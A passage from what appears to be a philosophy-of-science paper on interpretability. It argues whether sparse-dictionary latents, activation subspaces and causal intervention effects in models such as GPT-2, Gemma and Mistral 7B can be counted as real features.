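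Some explanations may well remain tied. Networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, and different interventions then suggest different explanations. Looking for the smallest faithful circuit doesn't always break the tie, because many incompatible circuits can qualify. The paper takes the pragmatic view that explanations are useful models, but a realist can still claim to have found the network's algorithm, given evidence that rules out the others.

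### Latents, subspaces and effects

The charge of instrumentalism is often correct for a single latent. A latent that other training runs don't reproduce may help someone sort documents, but there is no reason to call it more than useful. The stable latents in GPT-2 are different, because they seem to depend on what the network learned. The charge of relativism succeeds against anyone who thinks every latent is right from its own perspective, but not against someone who lets a probe and an ablation overrule the latent. If every latent were right, Gemma would both treat "short" as an S-word and not do so. Ordinary realists who think a network has a finite set of features could also cite the stable latents as evidence for their view.

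Perspectival realism best avoids instrumentalism and relativism when it is about subspaces. Instrumentalism about the weekday plane in Mistral 7B is hard to defend, since moving an activation within the plane changes the model's answer. Relativism is hardly a worry, because two sets of latents that span the same plane are like two coordinate systems, and we can convert between them. But the position then reduces entirely to ordinary realism, since the plane is there whichever latents cover it.

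Korznikov and colleagues offer some evidence against the idea that latents are meaningful in groups. When they gave a classifier the five latents that best indicated a concept, the trained dictionaries beat the best controls by only 3% to 8%. But this is weak evidence about planes, because five latents chosen for their predictive value needn't cover a subspace.

Relativism is not a threat to claims about causal effects, because two people who add the same vector to the same activation on the same text get the same output. These effects are also very close to Chakravartty's dispositions, so an ordinary realist can accept them. Instrumentalism is the more serious worry, because an instrumentalist already believes in the effects that people have observed. Calling an effect real adds the expectation that it will hold in cases nobody has tried. That expectation matters to a developer who suppresses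 a direction to prevent some behaviour, but networks with quite different features could meet it. Conversely, a network may use a feature and still give the same output when a researcher removes it, because another pathway compensates, so one ablation without an effect is poor evidence that the feature does nothing.
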